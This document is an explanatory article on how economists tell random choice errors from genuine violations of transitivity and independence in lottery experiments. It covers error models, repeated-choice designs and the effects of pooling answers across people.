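# Telling random choice error from systematic preference violation

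## Why one inconsistent set of choices proves little

Decision theory describes a person as having preferences, which rank the options open to her, and as choosing the option she ranks highest. Economists and psychologists test the theory by offering people simple choices, most often between lotteries (gambles with stated prizes and probabilities). But people who face the same pair of lotteries twice often choose differently the second time, and their answers to related questions are sometimes inconsistent with any coherent ranking.

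Such a contradiction can mean that the person has a coherent ranking but answered a question wrongly, or that her preferences are stably incoherent. Researchers have argued for some 70 years over how to tell these apart, according to Birnbaum's *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021). One set of contradictory answers cannot show which is true, because small, ordinary rates of error produce the same contradictions quite often.

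### Preferences and their axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* builds the formal theory from a single relation, weak preference. A person weakly prefers x to y if she considers x at least as preferable as y. She strictly prefers x if she weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, and she is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other. For example, someone who would rather have a sure 10 euros than a coin flip for 25 strictly prefers the 10 euros.

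Two axioms turn the relation into a ranking. Completeness means she can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then she finds x at least as good as z. So if she prefers the sure 10 euros to the coin flip for 25, and the coin flip to a 10% chance of 100, she must prefer the sure 10 euros to the 10% chance of 100. Anyone who strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has a preference cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, but most decision theorists still want it to be possible to fill in the missing preferences without violating transitivity.

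If both axioms hold over a finite set of options, each option can be assigned a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred options. Expected utility theory adds that the value of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a person's utility for money is its square root. A sure 16 then has a utility of 4, and an 80% chance of 21 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4.58, or about 3.67. She takes the sure 16, although the gamble pays more on average (16.8).

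The averaging rule depends on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a mixture of A with some third lottery to the same mixture of B with that third lottery. Suppose she prefers the sure 16 to the 80% chance of 21. If a draw now gives her only a one-in-four chance of receiving her pick, and otherwise nothing, her preference should stay the same because the draw affects both options alike.

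First-order stochastic dominance is a weaker and less disputed standard. One lottery dominates another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower than the other's, and is higher for some amount. In a minimal example from *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010), an even chance of 20 euros or 5 cents dominates an even chance of 20 euros or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money to less should take the first.

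### A triple and a common ratio pair

To test transitivity, an experimenter offers a person each pair from three options, x, y and z. Any three options will do in principle, but researchers pick ones for which some rival theory predicts a cycle. One triple that Birnbaum used, taken from an earlier experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, has three equally likely prizes in each lottery: 15, 15 and 3 for x; 10, 10 and 10 for y; 27, 5 and 5 for z. If each lottery is drawn independently, x pays more than y with probability 2/3, y pays more than z with probability 2/3, and z pays more than x with probability 5/9. A real preference cycle is therefore at least conceivable, because a person who always picks the likelier winner will choose x over y, y over z and z over x, and could explain why.

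The usual test of independence takes two pairs of lotteries. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, use this example:

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 for sure | 80% chance of 21 |
| Second | 25% chance of 16 | 20% chance of 21 |

The first pair offers a sure 16 or an 80% chance of 21. Dividing both winning probabilities by four gives the second pair, a 25% chance of 16 or a 20% chance of 21. Under expected utility, the division shrinks both values by the same factor, so their order stays the same and anyone who takes the safer option in one pair must take it in the other. Many people take the sure 16 in the first pair but the 20% chance of 21 in the second. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect, and it is one of the best-known pieces of evidence against expected utility.

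### Four reasons why answers vary

The simplest explanation for inconsistent choices is error in carrying out a fixed preference. Birnbaum notes that a person may, for example, misread the problem, forget part of it, fail to put the information together, or press the wrong button. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, cites experiments in which people switched answers within minutes, with no change in their wealth or anything else obviously relevant to the decision. Switching rates of 15% to 30% are not uncommon in the studies that Loomes and colleagues cite.

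Alternatively, the preference itself may change between choices. A person may feel optimistic at one moment and cautious at the next, and choose what she prefers both times. Loomes and colleagues use their dominance example to show that changing preferences and errors can produce different choices. An error can lead her to choose the dominated lottery, but a change in her appetite for risk cannot, because she always prefers 5 cents to nothing.

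Differences between people matter whenever a researcher pools answers. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, imagines a group in which a third of the members rank the options x, y, z, a third y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Two thirds of the group prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though no member's preferences do. The two common ratio choices avoid this problem. If every member follows expected utility without error, the same people take the safer option in both choices, so differences in taste alone cannot make the two proportions differ.

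Finally, people may vary their answers on purpose. Expected utility rules out a strict preference for doing this, because a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. Other theories allow it, for instance when a person is unsure how to value the options and hedges between them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested for this preference directly. They asked some questions three times at scattered points in a session, without warning, and others three times in a row after telling participants about the repetition. Moods and misreadings should not change much from one second to the next, yet 71% of participants gave different answers to at least one question that they knew was a repeat. When offered a coin flip for a small fee, 29% paid for it at least once. Interpreting the changed answers as deliberate requires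 assuming that preferences stay fixed during consecutive repetitions, as Agranov and Ortoleva point out.

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary inconsistency comes from deliberate randomizing. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomize when offered the option, but argue that inconsistency mostly reflects how close two options are in value. The earlier experiment used only lottery pairs that were very close in utility or far apart, which made the effect of closeness hard to see. In the data Alós-Ferrer and colleagues collected, closeness predicted inconsistency well. They also asked the same people how they would like to mix two lotteries, and rejected the hypothesis that the answers match the proportions in repeated choices. By contrast, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated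 the earlier finding of persistent variation and concluded that task difficulty does not explain it. The comparison within the same people seems the stronger evidence, at least against treating every switch as deliberate, but it does not show that ordinary data contain no deliberate switches.

### How errors alone make a cycle

Take a chooser who ranks x above y and y above z, and whose ranking never changes. On each pair she errs with probability 0.113, independently of the other pairs. (An error with a fixed probability, whatever the options, is known as a tremble.) Her correct answers are x over y, y over z and x over z. There are eight possible sets of answers:

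| Answers | Errors | Probability | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y, y over z, x over z | 0 | 0.698 | ranking x, y, z |
| y over x, y over z, x over z | 1 | 0.089 | ranking y, x, z |
| x over y, z over y, x over z | 1 | 0.089 | ranking x, z, y |
| x over y, y over z, z over x | 1 | 0.089 | cycle |
| y over x, z over y, x over z | 2 | 0.011 | opposite cycle |
| y over x, y over z, z over x | 2 | 0.011 | ranking y, z, x |
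| x over y, z over y, z over x | 2 | 0.011 | ranking z, x, y |
| y over x, z over y, z over x | 3 | 0.001 | ranking z, y, x |

The first cycle requires one error, on the pair x and z, and has probability 0.887 × 0.887 × 0.113, or about 0.089. The opposite cycle requires two errors and has probability 0.113 × 0.113 × 0.887, or about 0.011. Together, the two cycles occur in 10% of triples, although the chooser never has a cyclic preference.

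An error rate of 0.113 is not unusually high. If e is the error rate, her two answers to a repeated question differ when she errs exactly once, which has probability 2e(1 − e), here about 20%. The two cycles together have probability e(1 − e), half of that. Under this simple model, switching rates between 15% and 30% imply cycles in 7.5% to 15% of triples.

The imbalance between the two cycles is more misleading than their number. Random error can make one cycle much more common than the other, as in the example above, where the first is eight times as common as the second. Among 100 such choosers, we would expect about nine cycles of the first kind and one of the second. A standard sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, which many journals would print as a significant result. Researchers once took such a surplus, when a theory predicted it, as evidence of real intransitivity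 because they expected errors to fall evenly in both directions. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, estimated error probabilities together with the shares of people holding each preference pattern. They found that a model that included truly intransitive people did no better than one without them.

Birnbaum applied the same arithmetic to an experiment by Brett Day and Graham Loomes, who had found that the more common cycle changed direction when they divided all the winning probabilities in a triple by four. They counted 10 cycles one way and 4 the other in the original triple, and 3 and 14 after the division. Birnbaum assumed that everyone ranks the safer lotteries higher in the first triple and the riskier ones higher in the second, with an error rate of 0.2 throughout. For 100 people, these assumptions predict 13 and 3 cycles in the first triple, and 3 and 13 in the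 second. Because transitive preferences with random error fit the counts, the counts cannot show that the participants were intransitive, although the fit does not prove that they were transitive.

Unequal error rates can even make the cycle that needs two errors more common than the cycle that needs only one. Suppose the chooser who ranks x above y and y above z errs with probability 0.4 on x and y, 0.3 on y and z, and 0.1 on x and z. The two-error cycle then has probability 0.108, and the one-error cycle has probability 0.042. A researcher who doesn't know the error rate for each pair can infer little from which cycle occurs more often.

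Changing preferences can produce cycles as easily as errors can. Suppose that before each choice, a person draws one of the three rankings from the group example at random, with each equally likely, and follows it perfectly. She picks x over y, y over z and z over x with probability 2/3 each, so she makes all three choices with probability 8/27, or nearly 30%. The opposite cycle has probability 1/27. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) found that 8/27 is also the upper limit on the probability of a cycle when a person compares lotteries by sampling one outcome from each.

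Noise can also hide a real cycle. If a person truly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and errs at the same rate of 0.113, their answers will be transitive about 30% of the time, so a single transitive set of answers is no better evidence than a single cyclic one.

The common ratio pair has the same weakness. A chooser who always prefers the safer option, but errs with probability 0.1 in the first pair and 0.3 in the second, will show the common ratio effect 27% of the time and the reverse pattern 7% of the time, even though her preferences don't violate independence. Whether errors are more common in the second pair depends on the form of the noise. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that without strong assumptions about the noise, the observed effect reveals little about the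 underlying preference.

### Why it matters which it is

Repeating each question and taking the majority answer removes most independent errors. The chooser who errs 11.3% of the time on a single question gives the wrong majority answer about 1.2% of the time over five repetitions, and less than 0.1% of the time over eleven. With more repetitions, her cycles almost disappear, whereas a true cycle becomes clearer.

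Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) write in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that violations caused by noise pose little problem for the theory, but that no utility function can represent a truly cyclic preference. The distinction also matters in practice. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) observe in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that predictions about what a person will choose next, and judgments about what would be good for her, depend heavily on how one interprets her varying answers. An adviser who knows that a client slips now and then can ask her again. But if the client has a stable cycle, she will give the same cyclic answers, and a trader who has learned the cycle may be able to charge her for trading around it, a scheme known as a money pump.

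## Collecting repeated choices

An experimenter has to ask a person the same question more than once to find out how much her answers vary. The experimenter uses the answers to estimate her choice probability p(x,y), the chance that she picks x when offered x or y. Experimenters who ask each question only twice usually report the switching rate instead, which is the share of repeated problems in which a person's two answers differ. Both are easy to mismeasure because people remember their earlier answers, learn during the session and respond to how the experimenter pays them.

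### Building the experiment

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee ran an early experiment of this kind at Harvard from February to May 1949 and published it in 1951. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, traces their use of repetition to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. Thurstone had pointed out that a person who compares the brightness of two lights several times does not always pick the same one, and he ranked the lights by how often she picked each. Mosteller and Nogee applied this idea to bets by having ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard decide repeatedly whether to bet that they could beat a given poker hand by rolling five dice. They won a stated sum if they succeeded and lost 5 cents if they failed. If a person accepted a bet about half the time, Mosteller and Nogee counted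 her as indifferent between accepting and refusing it.

Most later experiments offer two lotteries at a time. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave each participant the same 100 pairs on two separate occasions. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, repeated pairs within one session. Each of 204 participants saw 100 pairs, one per screen, in two blocks of 50. Twelve pairs appeared in both blocks, always 50 screens apart. Seven filler pairs at the start of each block let participants warm up, and seven more kept the repeated pairs away from the end, where attention might fade. A short unpaid survey between the blocks gave participants a break and made them less likely to remember their earlier answers.

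Such spacing matters because people who remember an answer can repeat it. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave business students 12 pairs of lotteries in random order, plus a repeat of one pair. Overall, 31.6% of 348 students reversed their choice. The rate was 13.3% (4 out of 30) when the repeat came directly after the original, and 24.1% when at most three other pairs came in between. These figures imply about 35% for students who had four or more pairs in between. Since Camerer randomized the order, forgetting is a likely reason for the increase, and an experimenter who places repeats close together will probably overestimate people's consistency.

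The position of the options can also mislead the experimenter. Someone who picks the left-hand lottery whenever she can't decide will seem to have a stable preference if the same lottery is always on the left. If the experimenter swaps the sides between repetitions, the same habit will make her switch lotteries. Camerer varied the sides at random and found little sign of such habits. Students chose the right-hand lottery 50.77% of the time, and they reversed their choices about as often whether or not the sides had changed.

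Paying for every choice would give people a reason to vary their answers. A person who expects to receive the winnings from four identical problems can spread her risk by taking the risky lottery twice and the safe one twice. Experimenters therefore usually pay for only one choice, drawn at random at the end of the session. People will then treat each choice as if it were the only one, under certain assumptions that include a version of the independence axiom. This is a problem if the experiment is supposed to test independence. Wilcox notes that weaker assumptions would also suffice, and that researchers disagree about how well the method works in practice. In Camerer's experiment, students who played a lottery for money reversed their choices about as often as those who received a flat $2.

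The number of repetitions determines how much an experimenter can learn about one person. If her answers are independent, the standard error of her estimated choice probability is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of repetitions. For a true probability of 0.8, it is 0.20 with 4 repetitions and 0.09 with 20. Camerer's single repeat per student was enough to estimate a rate for the group, but not for any individual. Loomes and colleagues used six repetitions, a common ratio experiment in Zurich used eleven, and the psychologist Amos Tversky used 20 in a 1969 study. More repetitions require fewer different questions or longer sessions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked about 37 pairs four times each and another 20 once, for a total of 168 choices before the second part of the experiment.

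Spreading the repetitions over several days makes subjects less likely to remember their earlier choices, but it gives other things time to change. Wilcox (2008) pointed out that this is a concern with Orme and Hey's data, because their two rounds were days apart. Such changes are less of a concern when the repetitions are only minutes apart, as in Camerer's experiment, one that Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published in 1989, and the common ratio experiment in Ballinger and Wilcox's *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (1997).

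Learning is harder to prevent. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people the same 15 sets of lotteries five times, without any feedback. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fit a strict ranking and 40% made choices that fit expected utility, both nearly double the first-round shares. Memory alone would not explain the improvement, because a person who repeated her first answers would also repeat her violations. Averaging over all five rounds will mix early confusion with more settled choices, so comparing the first round with the last is worthwhile.

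### From switching rates to error rates

A person with a fixed preference who errs independently with probability e gives two different answers when she errs exactly once, so her switching rate is

s = 2e(1 − e).

Solving for the smaller value of e gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2s))/2. A switching rate of 20% therefore implies an error rate of about 11%. The other solution, 89%, would mean that she nearly always picks the lottery she likes less. The table applies the formula to the main experiments.

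| Experiment | Time between repetitions | Switching rate | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosteller and Nogee (1951) | Repeated bets over four months | 15–30% | 8–18% |
| Starmer and Sugden (1989) | Minutes | 26.5% | 16% |
| Camerer (1989) | Minutes | 31.6% | 20% |
| Orme and Hey (1994) | Days | 15–30% | 8–18% |
| Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) | Minutes | 15–30% | 8–18% |
| Loomes and Sugden (1998) | Minutes | 18.4% | 10% |

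Loomes and colleagues give the range of 15% to 30% for these experiments as a group, not for each one separately. Camerer quotes the figure for Starmer and Sugden from a 1987 paper they wrote.

Someone who picks x with probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), whatever the reason. To call the rarer answer an error, we have to assume that she strictly prefers the other option and that her preference stayed the same. But she may have changed her mind, or she may be indifferent and pick at random, since most experiments do not let people say that they have no preference. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that about half of the participants who behaved consistently with utility theory throughout were indifferent between at least two lotteries.

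The formula also requires independent errors. If a person remembers a wrong answer and repeats it, she switches less often, so the estimated error rate is too low. Someone who misreads a question the same way every time never switches, so her estimated error rate is zero.

Finally, a single error rate for a whole experiment doesn't capture the differences between questions or between people. In the experiment by Loomes and Sugden, 92 people answered 40 ordinary questions twice and switched in 676 out of 3,680 cases. In five further questions, one lottery dominated the other, and people chose the worse lottery in only 13 out of 920 answers. Averaging over easy and hard questions also biases the estimate. If people never switch on half of the questions and switch 40% of the time on the other half, the overall switching rate is 20%, which converts to an error rate of 11%, although the true average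 is 14%.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report how often a person's four answers to the same question were not all the same (18.79% of cases), rather than a switching rate. Half of the six possible pairs of answers differ when the answers split three to one, and two thirds differ when they split evenly. The switching rate in their data must therefore lie between 9.4% and 12.5%. This is lower than in the older experiments, perhaps because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues included pairs of lotteries in which one was clearly better.

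### Switching on purpose

In the experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, 90% of the 80 students gave different answers to at least one question when its three repetitions were far apart. This is compatible with moderate switching rates, because each student had many chances to be inconsistent. Nearly all the variation came from four hard pairs, in which neither lottery was obviously better. On each of these, between 39% and 51% of students did not give the same answer all three times. When three answers are not all the same, two of the three pairs of answers differ, so the switching rates were two-thirds of those shares, or between 26% and 34%.

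The rates hardly fell when the repetitions were consecutive and announced. Between 33% and 48% of students still varied their answers to each hard question, which gives switching rates of 22% to 32%. They took a median of 7 seconds over a hard question the first time and 2 seconds each time after that, about as long as it took them to move the mouse and click, so it seems unlikely that they were reworking the problem and reaching a different conclusion. When asked afterwards why they had varied their answers, 79% of them described it as a deliberate choice, and nobody described it as a mistake. Many said they wanted to hedge or diversify.

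Paying for one random choice does not remove this motive. If the draw falls on one of the three repetitions, a student who picked x once and y twice has a one-in-three chance of receiving x, so she can create her own mixture of the two lotteries. Outside the main experiment, 13 of 26 students at Caltech also varied their answers to a hard question when prizes were ten times as large. So did 34% of 47 students who chose between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 who chose how to divide money among themselves and two others.

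If people vary their choices on purpose, it is wrong to call the variation error. Suppose a person wants a mixture of two thirds x and one third y, and chooses accordingly. She will switch 44% of the time, and the formula will give an error rate of one third, although she has made no errors. Taking her majority answer as her true preference would also be a mistake, because she prefers the mixture. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomization best explains why 61% of students varied their answers in both parts of the experiment. Another 23% varied them only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits errors or changing preferences equally well.

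However, these results may not carry over to experiments with unannounced repetitions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that telling people about the repetitions may encourage them to vary their answers by drawing attention to that possibility. Consistent with this, Camerer found a reversal rate of only 13.3% when a pair appeared twice in succession without an announcement, but that figure comes from 30 students and different lotteries, so the comparison is weak. In one of the experiments by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, people could also pay to let a coin flip decide, but they did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 out of 221 never did. The rates from announced repetitions therefore probably overstate how much ordinary switching is deliberate.

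### Why pooling people misleads

Estimating one person's choice probabilities takes many repetitions, so researchers often pool the answers of a group. Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that pooling hides how individuals choose. If 60% of answers favor x over y, every person may be choosing x with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose x while the others always choose y. Repeating the question would distinguish the two cases, because people would switch answers 48% of the time in the first and never in the second.

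Si illustrates the danger with an experiment by John Clithero on choices between snacks. In the pooled data, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. These proportions violate strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if x is chosen over y and y over z at least half the time, x is chosen over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. KitKat should therefore have been chosen over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time.

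The condition makes sense for one person whose choices depend only on how far apart the options are in value. If KitKat is better than M&M's and M&M's are better than Fruit Snacks, the gap between KitKat and Fruit Snacks is the widest of the three and should produce the fewest errors. A researcher who treated the group as one such person might conclude that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are unusually hard to compare. But the following group produces exactly the same proportions, even though each member has a fixed ranking and never errs:

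| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Everyone except the 16% prefers KitKat to M&M's, which gives 84%. Only the 58% prefer M&M's to Fruit Snacks. They and the last 3% prefer KitKat to Fruit Snacks, which gives 61%. The other 39% like Fruit Snacks best.

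Si developed a statistical test of whether differences between people can explain such violations, and applied it to Clithero's full data and to an experiment on judging the similarity of images. In both cases, differences between people explained the violations well, and better than differences in how hard the options were to compare. But differences between people cannot explain every pattern of choices. Suppose a group chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time. If each person had a fixed ranking, at least 80% would have to prefer both A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C, so the 60% would be impossible. Si shows that this remains true if people make errors that depend only on the difference in value.

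Error rates differ between people too. Ballinger and Wilcox tested several assumptions used to draw conclusions from pooled common ratio data. The assumptions about how people differ, which give pooled tests much of their power, all failed. A researcher testing whether a particular person violates an axiom therefore needs that person's repeated answers, or a model in which both preferences and error rates can vary between people.

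## Choosing a model of error

A switching rate measures how often a person's answers vary, but not how the variation depends on the options. To decide whether a pattern of choices violates an axiom, a researcher has to combine a theory of preference with a model of error and work out which choice probabilities the combination allows. Economists mostly choose among trembles, Fechnerian noise and random preference. Each puts the randomness in a different part of the decision process, so they can imply different choice probabilities for a person with coherent preferences.

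### The three models

With a tremble, the chooser picks the option she likes less with a fixed probability e:

p(x,y) = 1 − e if she prefers x to y, and e if she prefers y to x.

David Harless and Colin Camerer used trembles in 1994 to compare theories of choice under risk. In a tremble model, as Carbone and Hey explain in *Which Error Story is Best?* (1999), the error rate does not depend on the question, so a chooser errs as often when one option is far better as when the two are nearly equal. True-and-error models allow each question its own error rate. Some researchers describe a tremble as a lapse of attention in which the chooser picks at random. Half of those picks will be right by chance, so a lapse rate of ω gives an error rate of ω/2.

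Fechnerian noise, named after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, affects the comparison of values:

p(x,y) = F(v(x) − v(y)).

Here v(x) is the value the theory of preference assigns to x, such as its expected utility. F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2 and F(−d) = 1 − F(d). The logit form is F(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−λd)), where a higher λ means less noise. The probit form is F(d) = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Hey and Orme (1994) used normally distributed noise. In the earlier example, the person with square-root utility valued a sure 16 at 4 and an 80% chance of 21 at 3.67. With logit noise and λ = 4, she takes the sure 16 about 79% of the time.

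Random preference moves the randomness into the preference itself. Before each choice, the person draws a utility function u from a distribution, and then follows it without error:

p(x,y) = Pr[the expected utility of x under u is higher than that of y].

Wilcox compares the random preference model to an urn of utility functions, from which the decision maker draws one for each choice and then puts it back. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed the model in 1995 from a 1963 proposal by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. If every function in the urn obeys expected utility, the model is called random expected utility. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out its axioms in 2006. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes the main axiom, Linearity, as a version of the independence axiom for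 choice probabilities. Linearity requires that mixing both options with the same third lottery leaves the choice probability unchanged.

Choices from a single pair of lotteries cannot distinguish these models. A person also takes the sure 16 in 79% of choices if she trembles with probability 0.21, or if she draws the square-root function 79% of the time and otherwise chooses by average payoff.

All of these models are related to random utility, the class in which each choice follows a transitive ranking drawn from a probability distribution. Random preference belongs to it by definition. So does Fechnerian noise when it comes from adding an independent, identically distributed shock to the value of each option. A constant tremble with error rate e also fits for choices between pairs, because it gives the same probabilities as a person who follows her own ranking with probability 1 − 2e and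 otherwise picks a ranking at random. But if the error rate varies between questions, trembles can fall outside the class. Suppose she ranks x above y and y above z, and errs with probability 0.1 on the neighboring pairs and 0.4 on x and z. Then p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2.

The terminology can be confusing because some economists use "random utility" only for models that add shocks to the options' values, and contrast these with random preference models. Keffert and Schweizer (2024) do this in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*.

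When independent shocks are added to expected utilities, each draw gives a transitive ranking of the lotteries, but the ranking violates the independence axiom with probability one because the shock to a lottery is unrelated to the shocks to its mixtures. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this a reason to prefer random expected utility. The objection is strongest if the shocks represent changing tastes, since there is no reason to expect slips in calculation to obey the axiom.

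### What the models predict

The table assumes that the underlying preferences follow expected utility.

| Situation | Constant tremble | Fechnerian noise | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option dominates the other | Picks the dominated option with probability e | Picks the dominated option up to half the time, most often when its disadvantage is small | Never picks the dominated option |
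| Close and distant pairs | Same error rate | More errors in close pairs | Closeness in average value has no effect of its own; what matters is how often the drawn utility functions disagree |
| Both winning probabilities divided by the same number | Same choice probability | Choice probability moves toward 1/2 | Same choice probability |

The difference is clearest for dominated options. In the earlier pair, one lottery offers an even chance of 20 euros or 5 cents, and the other an even chance of 20 euros or nothing. For the square-root chooser with λ = 4, the two differ in value by only 0.11, so the Fechnerian model predicts that she will pick the dominated lottery 39% of the time. A tremble model predicts an error rate no higher than for any other pair, and random preference predicts no errors.

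In Loomes and Sugden's 1998 experiment, the switching rate on ordinary questions implied an error rate of about 10%. A constant tremble at that rate would produce roughly 92 dominated choices in 920 answers, but people made only 13. *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) cites the experiment as evidence that a constant error rate is inadequate in most circumstances, and notes that the basic Fechnerian model predicts many more dominated choices than people usually make. Random preference comes closest, but it cannot explain the 13 dominated choices in the experiment.

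Dividing both lotteries' winning probabilities by four also divides the difference in their values by four. The square-root chooser then takes the safer option 58% of the time instead of 79%, so Fechnerian noise alone can look like a common ratio effect.

### Comparing the models on data

Carbone and Hey compared trembles with Fechnerian noise using data from Orme and Hey's 80 participants. A good error model can fit badly if combined with the wrong theory of preference, so they combined each error model with nine theories, including expected utility. They fitted every combination to each person's choices separately, for each of the two rounds and for both together, which gave 4,320 fitted models. They ranked the combinations by fit, with a penalty for extra parameters.

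Trembles generally did better than Fechnerian noise, particularly with a version of rank-dependent theory, in which the weight of a prize depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other prizes. But individuals differed sharply. Eight of the nine best combinations of theory and error model used trembles for one person and Fechnerian noise for another. Carbone and Hey tested whether the two error models were randomly ordered in each person's ranking. If they were, about four of the 80 people would have failed this test at the 5% level, but considerably more did. They concluded that looking for one best error model for everybody would be seriously misleading.

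Orme and Hey's questions included no pairs with a dominated option, so the comparison left out the choices on which trembles and Fechnerian noise do worst. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, used the data from the 1998 experiment, in which 92 people had each faced 90 problems, including such pairs. They compared all three error models, alone and in combination, with both expected utility and rank-dependent theory. The best model used random preference with a tremble, together with rank-dependent theory. With a lapse rate of ω, the combined model is

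p(x,y) = (1 − ω) × Pr[the drawn preference favors x] + ω/2.

Adding a tremble, a small probability of choosing at random, allows for a few dominated choices without predicting many. Observing 13 dominated choices in 920 would imply a tremble probability of 2.8%, because a random choice between two options picks the dominated one half the time. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden found that trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, and that their choices moved closer to expected utility. Some apparent violations early in an experiment may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the task.

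A model that fits existing choices best may not be best at predicting new ones. Wilcox compared four error models on Orme and Hey's data: random preference, two models that add noise to values, and his own model, contextual utility, which divides the value difference by the range of utilities at stake in the pair. When he fitted all four to the same choices, contextual utility fit only slightly better than the others. He then estimated the models from lotteries with prizes of £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, and used the estimates to predict choices between lotteries with prizes of £10, £20 and £30. This was a demanding test, because people chose the safer lottery 76% of the time in the first two sets and only 38% of the time in the third.

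Contextual utility predicted these choices significantly better than each of the other error models. With the worst-fitting model excluded, changing the error model improved the log-likelihood (a standard measure of fit) by up to 113 points, whereas replacing expected utility with rank-dependent theory improved it by at most 21. A researcher who wants to predict choices at new stakes may therefore gain more from a better error model than from a better theory of preference.

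Other data count against contextual utility. Butler and colleagues gave 138 people repeated choices between a bet and an alternative. The bet offered either a 65% or 90% chance of £10 or a 25% chance of £40. The alternative was either a sure amount from £4 to £10 or a 10% to 25% chance of £60. The noisier a bet's value, the more gradually people should switch away from it as the alternative improves. If each bet has its own independent noise, as the basic Fechnerian model assumes, the same bet should be noisier against both sets of alternatives. But the £40 bet seemed noisier than the £10 bets when the alternatives were sure amounts, and less noisy when they were £60 lotteries.

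Random preference can explain this, because a change in a person's attitude to risk matters more when the two options differ more in risk. The £40 bet differs more in risk from a sure amount than the £10 bet does, but less from a long shot at £60. In their calibrations, Butler and colleagues also reproduced the pattern with a Fechnerian variant by Pavlo Blavatskyy, but not with contextual utility. *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models* (2022), a later laboratory study, also rejected the hypothesis that people choose an option more often the more strongly they prefer it.

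### When more risk aversion means riskier choices

Fechnerian noise creates another problem when researchers use it to measure attitudes to risk. They often assume that the utility of an amount z is z^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), or the logarithm of z when ρ = 1, where ρ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A person with ρ = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a person with a higher ρ will give up more money to avoid risk.

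Suppose five people with different values of ρ choose between a sure 100 and an even chance of 50 or 150. The table shows how often each takes the sure 100 under ordinary logit noise (λ = 2) and under contextual utility (λ = 10). The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble.

| ρ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Utility advantage of the sure 100 | Takes the sure 100: ordinary noise | Takes the sure 100: contextual utility |
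|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 96.7 | 1.054 | 89% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 0.681 | 80% | 66% |
| 1 | 86.6 | 0.144 | 57% | 79% |
| 2 | 75.0 | 0.003 | 50% | 92% |

The person with ρ = 2 prefers a sure 76 to the gamble. Yet with ordinary noise, the model predicts that she will turn down a sure 100 half the time, much more often than less risk-averse people would.

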